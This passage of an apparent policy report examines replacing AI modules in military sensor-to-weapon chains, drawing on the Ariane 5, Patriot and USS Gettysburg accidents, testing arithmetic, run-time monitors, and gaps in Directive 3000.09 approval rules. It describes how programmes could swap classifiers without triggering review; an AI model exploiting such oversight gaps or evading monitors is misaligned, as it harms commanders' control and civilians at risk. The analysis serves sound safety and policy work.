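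| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks. |
| 23:24 to 23:26 | The ship announces by radio that it is engaging and fires two missiles, about 40 seconds apart. |
| 23:25 | The strike group's legal officer sees friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. A voice on the radio calls "Stop shooting at us". |
| About 23:30 | Almost five minutes have passed since the first report of the engagement without a cease-fire order from the strike group's battle watch captain. |

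Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the ship fired, so the outage alone cannot explain the mistake. Investigators also found a problem with the messages in which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity over the link. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, restoring it shortly before the engagement, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

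The crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were in the air. The few printed slides they had of the strike plan left out the plan for defensive patrols. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some returning strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who raised his concern with his superiors. Later, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on the cruiser's system as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

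The first jet was in fact at about 2,000 feet, preparing to land, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so the carrier had information that could have prevented the shot. The carrier controlled the fighters while the cruiser controlled air defence, and the two ships had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating together. They worked under command by negation, which lets a subordinate act unless a superior objects. Shukla argues that this rule suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control.

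The missile guidance worked well enough to destroy one jet and pass within one or two plane lengths of the other. The faults were in the connections that should have shown the people aiming the missiles what their targets were. The investigation still found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. Crew members failed to speak up and relied too heavily on what the ship's systems showed them, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

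U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official press release, attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" and cohesion, and lists no equipment fault. However, Navy officials told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF interoperability problem had affected ships well beyond the cruisers, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the accident on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives.

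The shared picture remained a problem after the accident. In March 2025 testers had USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Gettysburg, track targets with a destroyer over a CEC network, and they found performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, also found too little data to judge how effective that series of Aegis versions was. The Navy expected to finish testing the series in fiscal year 2027. The report doesn't discuss Gettysburg, so it can't establish what went wrong that night, but it does show that the Navy was sending ships to sea with combat software before it had finished testing how well the software worked in operations.

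### Failures that looked like information

In all three accidents, a failure inside the system was mistaken for information about the outside world. Ariane's main computer read diagnostic data as a change in the rocket's direction. Patriot's software counted the missing reply as one sign of an enemy missile. On Gettysburg, two friendly jets appeared as "unknown" to people who believed the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was working.

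The same thing could happen in the five-module chain from sensor to weapon. Suppose the fusion module also receives the positions of friendly vehicles, and that feed stops. The prioritiser then gets a correctly formatted list with no vehicle marked as friendly, and ranks every vehicle on it as a possible target. A better interface would use different messages for "no friendly vehicles nearby" and "friendly positions unavailable", and the display would show the second to the officer. Engineers can define these messages without knowing how the modules work inside, so the messages would remain in place after a change of vendor.

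It is harder to make a learned model send the warning at the right time. Ariane's navigation unit detected that a number had exceeded its limit, but a classifier that receives an image unlike anything in its training will usually still return a label and a score, and it may have no error to report. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error, which would have helped a rocket that couldn't fly without them. That recommendation needs care when applied to an AI classifier, which already does this by default. An officer also needs some sign that the estimate may be worthless and, unlike the rocket, could often do without it for a few minutes.

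### How well the lessons fit AI modules

Of the three cases, Ariane 5 is the closest to a swap, although its engineers put an existing component into a new rocket rather than a new component into an existing system. In both situations, evidence from the old combination may not hold for the new one. Arguing that a model is safe because it worked well in another command system relies on the same assumption that proved wrong on Ariane 5.

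These accidents also give supporters of frequent swaps a good argument for making replacement possible, because none of them began with a new part that didn't work. Ariane's developers kept software they no longer needed. The military knew for years that Mode 4 performed poorly but didn't fix it, and Gettysburg sailed with faults that better software might have removed. Vendors who could replace those parts within weeks might have saved lives. The accidents are a weaker argument for replacing parts without testing the combination, because that is the kind of test Ariane lacked.

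The board also wanted every critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. Suppliers of AI modules could do the same, though less precisely. A supplier can state the highest horizontal speed that a navigation unit can handle, but not exactly where a classifier stops working. It can state the conditions it tested, such as daylight video from drones at a certain height. A buyer who wants to use the classifier at night would then at least see that the declared tests didn't cover this. AI modules built on the same base model can also fail together, as Ariane's identical units did.

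The analogy is weakest for testing. Engineers could find the reason for Ariane's software failure in the code, and a single realistic simulation would have exposed it. A learned classifier may be right about 97 vehicles in 100 and wrong about the other three for reasons nobody can identify, so testers need many cases to estimate how often it fails and on what. Patriot's criteria were also easier to correct because they were written rules, and the British inquiry could see that they were too broad for Iraq. With a learned classifier, engineers would have to discover the same problem from its mistakes and then retrain it or change its threshold.

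But the arithmetic from Iraq applies to any classifier. A new model that halved Patriot's rate of wrongful shootdowns would still be expected to destroy one friendly aircraft in a campaign of the same size. Testers would need many tens of thousands of realistic encounters to measure such a rate with any confidence.

Human and organisational causes contributed so much to the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents that neither case is evidence about modules alone. A strike group that had trained together might have recognised the jets with the same equipment. The accidents also can't show how long an officer needs to get used to a new AI model, or whether people rely on AI as they relied on Patriot. They can't show how often a swap would go wrong either, because inquiries examine failures and leave out the many combinations that worked. The navigation unit, for example, had flown on Ariane 4 without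 this failure.

One organisational lesson from Gettysburg applies closely to AI modules. The ship's log recorded repeated IFF failures, but the people deciding whether to fire thought the system was working. If a vendor or integrator tests a new classifier and finds that it confuses ambulances with missile launchers in heavy rain, the finding is likely to end up in a test report, but the officer on duty when it rains needs to see it on the display.

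## How much has to be tested again after a swap?

Learned modules need many more tests than Ariane 5's software did, and the number grows with the number of possible module combinations. If the military keeps three candidate products for each slot in the five-module chain, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible configurations.

Suppose also that testers want to show that the system marks a friendly vehicle as a target in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. They need about 3,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials in total if the system fails once.

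| What testers cover | Configurations | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of modules | 243 | 729,000 |
| Every pair of modules at least once | 11 | 33,000 |
| Only the configuration about to go into use | 1 | 3,000 |

Testing every pair of modules takes few configurations because each configuration contains ten pairs. Eleven well-chosen configurations include all 90 possible pairs, and would reveal a prioritiser that misreads one vendor's scores. But there are 270 possible combinations of three modules, and 11 configurations can include at most 110 of them. Suppose a classifier gives inflated scores in rain, a certain prioritiser uses them without correction, and a certain display leaves out the weather warning. If the fault appears only when all three are present, the test plan could easily miss it. Covering every combination of three would take at least 27 configurations.

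A unit runs only one configuration at a time, so 3,000 trials is the most useful figure for a single swap. A test range that can stage 20 encounters a day with real vehicles would need 150 days to run those trials. If a simulated encounter takes ten seconds of computing, 100 machines could run all 729,000 trials in less than a day.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand video frames of the same lorry are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is also a modest standard, because at 1,000 tracks a shift, as in the earlier example, it would allow one such failure per shift. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials of one configuration without a failure.

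Engineers can usually test a few conditions and estimate what happens between them. An aircraft that flies well at two nearby speeds will probably fly well at the speeds in between, with known exceptions such as around the speed of sound. Learned models are less regular, and a small change in the input can produce a very different answer. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It also warns that test plans like the 11-configuration one, called covering arrays, may not capture the full range of a model's behaviour.

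### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 contains the Department of Defense's testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In the 2023 text, they apply however the military buys the weapon. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, a change can lead to three levels of further testing:

- Every change needs appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible.
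- These tests must identify any new operating states. If the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so directs, each new or revised state gets additional testing of its own.
- A change to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system, again at the director's instruction.

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". The state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. A loitering munition, for example, might have five states: waiting, searching, tracking, attacking and aborted. Its matrix would have 25 entries. One would show that the munition can go from searching to tracking, and another that it cannot go straight from searching to attacking.

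A new classifier can leave all of those entries unchanged. The munition can still go from searching to tracking, but it may now start tracking buses. The definition refers to a system's "ability" to make a transition, which fits a table of permitted and blocked moves better than a table of probabilities. Almost every new classifier would change the probabilities, but if the table only records which moves are permitted, a programme could replace the classifier without triggering the clause on whole-system testing.

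These terms are even harder to apply to a language model. If every text the model might be working on counts as a state, 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^500 states, too many to list. It is more practical to define states for the software around the model, such as reading reports, drafting a plan, waiting for approval and sending orders. The matrix then changes, and the clause applies, if engineers let the model send orders without waiting for approval, but the matrix stays the same if they install a model that drafts worse plans.

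That leaves the check on critical safety features, a term the directive doesn't define. A programme office could list these features in advance. If the list included "does not label ambulances as launchers", every new classifier would have to be tested to confirm that it made this mistake no more often than the old one. If the list included only the abort command and the limits on where the weapon may fly, a much worse classifier could pass.

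Section 3 of the directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms with new data. This requirement implies that slow correction is dangerous too, which lends some support to the case for frequent updates. But these testing rules, like the rest of the directive, may not apply to a targeting tool on a headquarters server.

### What the test manuals cover

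The Pentagon's more detailed instructions for testing AI leave out much the same kind of software. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". The AI guidebook discusses generative AI but acknowledges that testing such models is still at an early stage. A language model that recommends targets to an officer therefore falls outside the two documents with the most specific procedures, although general testing policy still applies.

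Image classifiers get much fuller treatment. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers must examine a model together with the other models and components it works with, and with the people who use it. They keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, which must include examples unlike those used in training. Before the system goes into use, the programme manager must decide which events will trigger another operational test. The test strategy must also name the measures that testers must repeat when sensors, data or threats change. A programme could make every replacement of a classifier a trigger for another operational test, but the manual doesn't require it.

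Testers also need access to the training data, the model's learned parameters and the training method. They can realistically get this for a classifier built under a military contract, but not for a commercial model bought with only interface rights. If the manual is extended to generative AI without changing this requirement, the Pentagon will have to negotiate access or accept weaker tests.

According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, deliberately changing a model in use may require new test data, new performance measures and a fresh validation. Programmes therefore have to permanently fund test teams and equipment that they might otherwise have given up once a system was in service, even though replaceable modules can shorten the work of connecting a new product.

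### Repeating old tests

The easiest way to check a new module is regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. Computers can run thousands of stored cases overnight. An integrator should compare the old and new answers case by case to catch negative flips, which are cases the old module got right and the new one gets wrong.

A stored set of tests also reflects the old model's mistakes. Suppose the old classifier confused fuel lorries with launchers, and engineers added 200 pictures of fuel lorries to the tests. The new classifier gets all 200 right but confuses concrete mixers with launchers. The tests miss this because the old model didn't make that mistake, so nobody added pictures of concrete mixers. If vendors see detailed results every time, they can also gradually fit their models to the tests. The manual's hidden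 data set reduces this risk, as long as the government keeps adding to it.

Language models create two more problems. They can answer the same question differently each time, so passing a test once proves little. Many of their tasks have no single correct answer to store and compare against. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook suggests metamorphic testing, which checks how an answer changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, if an analyst replaces "lorry" with "truck" in a report, the threat ranking should stay the same. This can expose inconsistency, but a model that consistently ranks the wrong vehicle first will pass.

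Testers can look for a model's worst failures with automated searches in which each result determines the next test. A search might start with a picture the classifier gets right, then vary the light, angle and background until the classifier gets it wrong. The failures it finds are specific to that model, so testers have to run the search again after every swap. Reusing the old test cases would check the new model only for the old one's weak points.

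### Simulating what testers cannot stage

Simulation can provide far more trials than a test range can, including trials of rare and dangerous events. But 3,000 simulated trials without a failure directly support a claim only about performance in the simulator. If the simulated smoke always has the same texture, a classifier may learn to work with that texture and still fail in real smoke.

The Department of Defense says in its AI guidebook that simulations are not yet ready for testing AI against realistic missions. A simulation validated for conventional weapons will probably have to be validated again before testers use it for AI, because a radar model accurate enough to test a missile's guidance may leave out small details that a learned classifier relies on. Swapping in a new classifier can raise the same problem again, since it may rely on different details.

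Testers can check part of this by recording real encounters, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the module's outputs in the two. If the outputs match for the old classifier but not for the new one, the simulation is no longer good enough. But recordings are scarce for the situations where simulation would help most, such as an attack with weapons that nobody has used yet.

### Testing each module against a contract

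Interface contracts of the kind Guertin proposes, which cover behaviour as well as format, could also reduce testing. Each contract would need to state what inputs the module is designed for and what it guarantees about its outputs. A classifier's contract might specify daylight images in which the vehicle is at least 40 pixels wide, and guarantee that the classifier misses no more than 5% of launchers in such images. The integrator would test each module against its contract, then work out whether the guarantees together make the system safe enough.

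The five-module chain would need tests of 15 modules instead of 243 configurations. At 3,000 trials each, that is 45,000 trials instead of 729,000. The saving is smaller if a serious failure in any one module can cause the system to fail. If each of the five modules fails at a rate just below 1 in 1,000, the system could fail nearly five times in 1,000. To keep the system's rate below 1 in 1,000, each module's rate has to be below about 1 in 5,000. Showing that takes about 15,000 trials per module without a serious failure, or 225,000 in all, and somewhat more if the testers want 95% confidence in the system's rate.

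The advantage is greater when a new candidate arrives. A fourth classifier would create 81 new configurations, because it could work with any combination of the other four modules. Testing them all would take 243,000 trials, compared with about 15,000 to test the classifier against its contract.

This method works only if the contracts cover every way one module can affect another. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense warns that a modular design can obscure growing dependencies between components, and that hidden links can cause failures to spread in ways that are hard to diagnose, though it also lists comparing competing products and reusing test equipment among the benefits of open architectures. For example, if the prioritiser has learned to discount the old classifier's inflated scores, both modules may meet their written contracts until the classifier is replaced. Contracts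 reduce the number of combinations that need a full test, but the integrator still has to run the new module with its neighbours.

Code isolation can also reduce testing. Engineers separate safety-critical software from the rest, so that a change to a non-critical part needs only a limited test. This works well for separating a drone's flight controls from its map colours. It is less useful for the software involved in using a weapon, where the parts are connected by the data they exchange. A classifier's errors can reach the officer in correctly formatted messages even if its code cannot affect any other software.

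### Limits around an untrusted module

Engineers can also accept that a module will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage it can do. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the module's output while the system runs. If the output looks unsafe, the monitor switches to a simpler and more dependable alternative, which can be another program or a person.

A separate program can enforce some limits regardless of which classifier is installed. For example, it could block any strike outside an approved area, after an approved time or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. Directive 3000.09 already calls for systems that complete engagements within the time and area their commanders intend, and otherwise stop or request operator input. Once engineers have tested such a limit thoroughly, they can keep it when they change the classifier and repeat only a small part of the tests.

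However, no rule of this kind can distinguish a launcher from a bus inside the approved area. The limit also depends on accurate information. If the fusion module misplaces the target by two kilometres, the program may approve a strike next to the hospital. The program would need its own source for the position, or at least a warning when the position is uncertain.

More advanced monitors are designed to detect when the model itself is unreliable. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook suggests that such a monitor might check whether an input lies outside the data used to develop the model, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the answer. Both results depend on the model, so after a swap engineers have to adapt the monitor to the new training data and test it again. This kind of monitor therefore saves much less work than a fixed limit. Engineers also have to show that the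 monitor switches to the alternative in time, that the alternative can do the job and that the parts don't disrupt each other. If the alternative is a person, the tests have to cover attention, fatigue and response time.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a safety study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had gone through the mandatory safety processes but had not begun its flight tests. Experts studied how the parts controlled one another, without running thousands of trials, and found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The rules for handing control between the person and the software were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself have been unsafe. A similar study after a swap might find a dangerous handover that random trials would rarely produce.

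### Running the new module beside the old one

In shadow running, the new module receives the same live data as the old one, but the system records the new module's answers without acting on them. Engineers then examine the cases where the two modules' answers differ. If a shift has 1,000 tracks and the answers differ on 5% of them, checking those 50 cases at five minutes each would take one person a little over four hours.

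This gives the integrator real data without letting the new module affect operations. Its main weakness is that nobody examines the cases where both modules make the same mistake. There will be more of these cases when the models share a base model or training data. Checking a random sample of the agreements would reveal frequent shared errors, but probably not rare ones.

Shadow running also can't show what would have happened if the system had acted on the new module's answers. Suppose the old classifier ignores a vehicle and the new one marks it as suspicious. In normal use, that label might send a drone closer to get better pictures for the classifier. In shadow mode the drone flies on, so the new classifier never gets those pictures. The officer doesn't see the new answers either, so the test can't measure whether people would trust them too much. Shadow running also requires two models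 to run at once, which a headquarters server can usually handle, but a small drone may lack the power and cooling.

In a staged release, people act on the new module's answers, at first only in a few units or on low-risk tasks. The Department of Defense recommends phased fielding for AI in its guidebook, along with performance thresholds that trigger intervention. A small first stage will reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If a module fails in 1 case in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is under 10% in the first 100 cases and about 63% in the first 1,000.

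If something goes wrong, engineers can restore the old module. The Department of Defense's manual tells test organisations to support the ability to return to earlier versions or safer modes. Rollback works best soon after the swap. If engineers have since retrained the prioritiser on the new classifier's scores, bringing back the old classifier creates a configuration that nobody has tested. They would also have to restore the old prioritiser, thresholds and prompts, and they would still need the right to use the old model. Rollback can't undo a strike, so it is better suited to summaries and rankings that people have time to check than to decisions to fire.

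### Thirty days and a smaller test office

Hegseth's January 2026 target leaves 30 days between a model's public release and its deployment. Running 3,000 trials in that time means 100 a day, including weekends. Computers can easily run that many, and a month may also be enough for regression tests, a search for new weak points and a week or two of shadow running. But it leaves little time for new test data, live trials or repairs. A vendor may also release its model while the testers are still busy with the previous one.

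Security approval can already take much longer than the 30 days. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that all three services he studied routinely need three to six months or more to authorise software on their networks. No service accepts another's test certificate by default, partly because each sets its own standards for sample sizes and valid methods. After the Air Force has spent a month testing a model, the Navy may test it again from the start. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, but Courtney expects it only by June 2027.

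Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, supports faster adoption. He proposes approving low-risk office tools within 72 hours and letting services accept each other's tests of mission-support tools within 15 days. Targeting and autonomous weapons would go through the full assurance process, with no fixed deadline. The distinction is sensible but would be hard to apply to software like Maven, which handles both targeting and intelligence analysis, a 15-day category, on the same screen.

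In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational testing, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that many of its functions were redundant. The military services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut didn't halve the amount of testing. But under Section 3 of Directive 3000.09, the director decides when a new operating state needs its own tests and when a change requires testing the whole system. More frequent swaps will leave the smaller staff with more of these decisions to prepare.

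The Department of War's new software rules, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on September 8, 2026. They direct the whole department to treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates". Teams should automate tests as far as practical and run them with every code change. The rules cover all software in acquisition or operational use, including the decision aids that the autonomy guidebook leaves out. For every AI-enabled capability, teams must set measurable benchmarks, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation.

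Even with these rules, the Department of War still requires independent testing, through operational tests in realistic conditions and periodic government tests of cyber resilience. But the paragraph on benchmarks doesn't say what has to happen when a new model replaces one already in use, so a team could repeat every benchmark or treat the new model as a routine update to an approved capability.

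The requirement for human review has a similar gap. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Replacing one classifier with another may fall outside this rule because an engineer can do it without AI-generated code, even though the swap changes the system's behaviour far more than a small correction would.

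### Is use in the field better evidence?

Officials have a serious argument for replacing long test campaigns with quick releases and feedback. Under the September rules, frequent deployment of working software is the main way to refine requirements, and testers are to accept validated automated results and operational telemetry (data that systems record while in use) as evidence. By the time a year-long test campaign produces excellent evidence about a model, three newer ones may have replaced it. During the campaign, the model already in service keeps its known faults while the enemy changes its camouflage. According to the Pentagon's own guidebooks, no amount of testing before deployment can cover everything an AI system will encounter.

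Field use also produces cases faster than range testing. A classifier that handles 1,000 tracks in each of three daily shifts processes 3,000 real cases a day, in real weather and against a real enemy. Few test ranges could match that in months.

But those cases count as trials only when somebody finds out what the objects were. If an officer rejects a recommendation, the log records a disagreement, but the officer may be the one who was wrong. If the classifier misses a launcher, the log may record nothing unusual. After a strike, smoke and wreckage can make it hard to tell what was there before. The easiest data to collect, such as speed and user satisfaction, are of little help in finding out what the objects were.

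Collecting evidence in the field also carries a risk that a simulator avoids. If the classifier marks a friendly vehicle as a target in 1 case in 1,000, the same day of use would produce about three such errors, and the officers on duty would have to catch each one. That may be acceptable for a tool that sorts reports for later reading, but for a module that feeds a weapon, the case for field feedback is much stronger once fixed limits and shadow running have removed the failures they can reveal.

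The September rules allow either approach. Testers must accept telemetry "as test evidence of sufficient operational fidelity", which could mean that they must first check whether the data represents real operations well enough, or that they should presume it does. To estimate how often a new classifier misses launchers, testers would need to have analysts review a random sample of the tracks it dismissed, including those no officer saw.

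## When does a swap need new approval under Directive 3000.09?

For most software, the programme office and the service that owns the system decide whether the military may use a new module once it has been tested. For some autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires three senior Pentagon officials to approve the weapon twice, and a later change may require their approval again. Whether a swap requires new approval depends on the kind of weapon and how much the changed weapon differs from the one they approved.

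### Which version of the directive applies

NSPM-11 set a deadline of September 3, 2026, for a revised directive, but no revision appears to be public. On September 16, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 text for the duty to allow human judgment. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning a new version. These reports don't rule out an unpublished revision. The White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, which may contain other rules. The rules described here come from the 2023 text because it is the latest version the public can check.

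NSPM-11 gives little indication of how the approval rules will change. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would stop a vendor from installing a new version unannounced. However, it does not cover how officials compare the modified system with the one they approved, so a programme office could comply by agreeing to every update.

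The directive has changed slowly until now. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that a 2017 update changed little of the language. A new version replaced it in 2023. CSIS points out that the yearly reviews under NSPM-11 are the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly revision could keep the rules closer to the technology, but the definitions used to approve a weapon may have changed by the time its classifier is replaced.

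### Two reviews, three officials each time

Senior Department of Defense officials review a weapon before it enters formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official changes because the first review concerns a design and the second concerns a finished weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
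|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its displays and the training allow it |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data inputs and use |
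| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The officials must also verify at the early stage that how the weapon chooses and attacks targets accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A classifier's errors bear directly on that check.

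The early review is hard to apply to replacement AI models. Formal development begins at an approval point called Milestone B in major programmes, and after the preliminary design review in others. A model that a company built for commercial customers may never pass through either point as a military project. The fielding review is more likely to apply, because the directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the military acquired it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a unit could try a new algorithm in an exercise without fielding approval. If the weapon requires that approval, the unit would need it before taking the weapon into combat.

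### Four exemptions and a waiver

Most weapons with some autonomy can avoid the senior review. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
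- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels already on operations, again only against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

An exempt weapon still needs testing and legal review. Acquisition rules should also require a programme to record why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. A later investigator could check the reasoning if the programme updates the record when a module changes.

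The exemption for defensive weapons is practical because a crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to select each one. But the exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, and both Patriot in 2003 and the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024 were guarding against missiles when they shot down friendly jets. Such systems would usually be exempt today, because the crew either selects each target or supervises a defence against incoming weapons. So a new classifier could enter service in an air-defence battery without senior review, even though its mistakes could kill a pilot.

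Some officers have thought the directive stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise every engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called this wrong. The directive allows weapons that engage without such an authorisation, and it exempts many counter-drone defences from the senior review. In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance intended to shorten the long approval process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The senior review should not delay approval of an operator-supervised system that guards a base against drones.

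A weapon that needs the review can still go into use without it if the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver for "urgent military need". Any of the officials who take part in the reviews may request one. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require a review afterwards. A department that had to replace a vendor's model within months during a war would have an obvious argument for a waiver.

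The waiver clause covers only the senior review and its conditions, so the duties to test changes and carry out legal reviews remain. Because the directive is department policy and not law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might be able to set aside some of those duties too, but there is no public evidence that it has tried.

### What makes a change substantial

The rule most relevant to swaps covers modified versions of autonomous weapons that have already passed the senior review. The Department of Defense requires new approval at both stages if a modified weapon's algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope" of the earlier approval.

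Four of the five are fairly easy to compare. If officials approved a loitering munition for use against radars in open desert, sending it after lorries in a city changes both the target and the environment. Algorithms are harder because people can compare them in at least two ways, by design and by behaviour. An engineer comparing designs might call a rival vendor's neural network completely different even if it gives the same answer in 999 cases out of 1,000, while a tester comparing behaviour might call a retrained copy of the old network substantially different because it now misses vehicles under camouflage nets.

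The phrase about scope partly answers the question, because the officials can decide how broad to make an approval. They could approve one exact version of a classifier, so that any replacement falls outside the scope. They could instead approve any classifier that meets stated limits on misses and false alarms in stated conditions, and a programme could then change vendors without returning to them. The directive doesn't require an approval to include such limits, and one that just describes "an AI-enabled seeker" would cover almost any new algorithm.

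Each weapon should have its own threshold for how different a new module can be before the swap needs new approval. Without a threshold, the programme that wants the new module also gets to judge how different it is. There are good reasons not to put a single number in the directive, because a rise in false alarms that hardly matters for a torpedo in deep water could be disastrous for a drone over a town, and developers might aim for the number instead of for a safe weapon.

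### Small changes that add up

Under the directive, the baseline for judging a modified weapon is the approved weapon, not the previous version. This matters because minor updates can add up to a large change. Suppose an approved weapon marks 1% of harmless vehicles as targets, and each update raises that rate by a tenth of its current value. If the vendor releases an update every three months, the rate reaches 1.95% after seven updates, in under two years.

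Gradual change would be almost impossible to notice if testers compared each version only with its predecessor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 163,000 harmless vehicles for each version. Detecting the whole rise from 1% to 1.95% takes only about 2,500 for each. Comparison with the approved weapon, which the directive calls for, therefore needs far fewer test vehicles to find gradual change.

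Comparing a new version with the approved one works only if somebody keeps the approved baseline, the exact configuration that officials approved after testing. The baseline includes the model, the thresholds, prompts and software around it, and the test results for each case. The directive does not explicitly require anyone to preserve these in working order. A military that runs a vendor's model on its own servers can store a copy if the contract allows it. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the old version may disappear when the vendor withdraws it, and the programme can then compare new versions only with old reports.

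The directive's list of five features doesn't include the data that a weapon receives from elsewhere in the chain. Suppose an approved autonomous weapon takes its tracks from a fusion module at headquarters, and headquarters replaces that module. The weapon's algorithms, missions and intended targets remain the same, but it may now attack different objects. The directive does require the officials to confirm before fielding that someone is monitoring changes in data inputs. A careful programme would examine the weapon again after the fusion module was replaced, but the text doesn't clearly require a new senior review.

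Programme staff who are unsure can consult the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from ten Pentagon offices, including those responsible for policy, law, AI and operational testing. The group can advise whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency asks. The people who would have to ask are often those whose schedule would slip if the weapon needed approval.

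### How the rules apply to four swaps

These results assume that the module is part of a weapon system, and that the directive therefore applies.

| Swap | Likely category | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A new classifier, with operators selecting each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A new prioritiser that offers a fixed batch of targets for one approval | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not |
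| A new pairing module that may engage a class of targets in a zone | Autonomous | Yes, unless one of the defensive exemptions applies |
| A new algorithm in an approved autonomous weapon | Autonomous | Only if it differs substantially and goes beyond the approved scope |

**The classifier.** The rules are clearest for this swap, though perhaps least satisfying. The weapon remains semi-autonomous however different the new classifier's labels are, because the operator still decides which targets to engage. The weapon also never needed senior approval, so there is no earlier approval to compare the new version against. The rule on substantial differences therefore doesn't apply to what may be the most common kind of swap.

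Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on. New seeker software can make those tactics inadequate. Suppose the old software searches within a radius of one kilometre, the new software searches within two, and other vehicles are scattered at random, with an average of one per ten square kilometres. The chance that no other vehicle is in the search area then falls from 73% to 28%. The crew would need new tactics to keep the weapon semi-autonomous in practice. But the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to engage, so a programme might keep the semi-autonomous label without changing the tactics.

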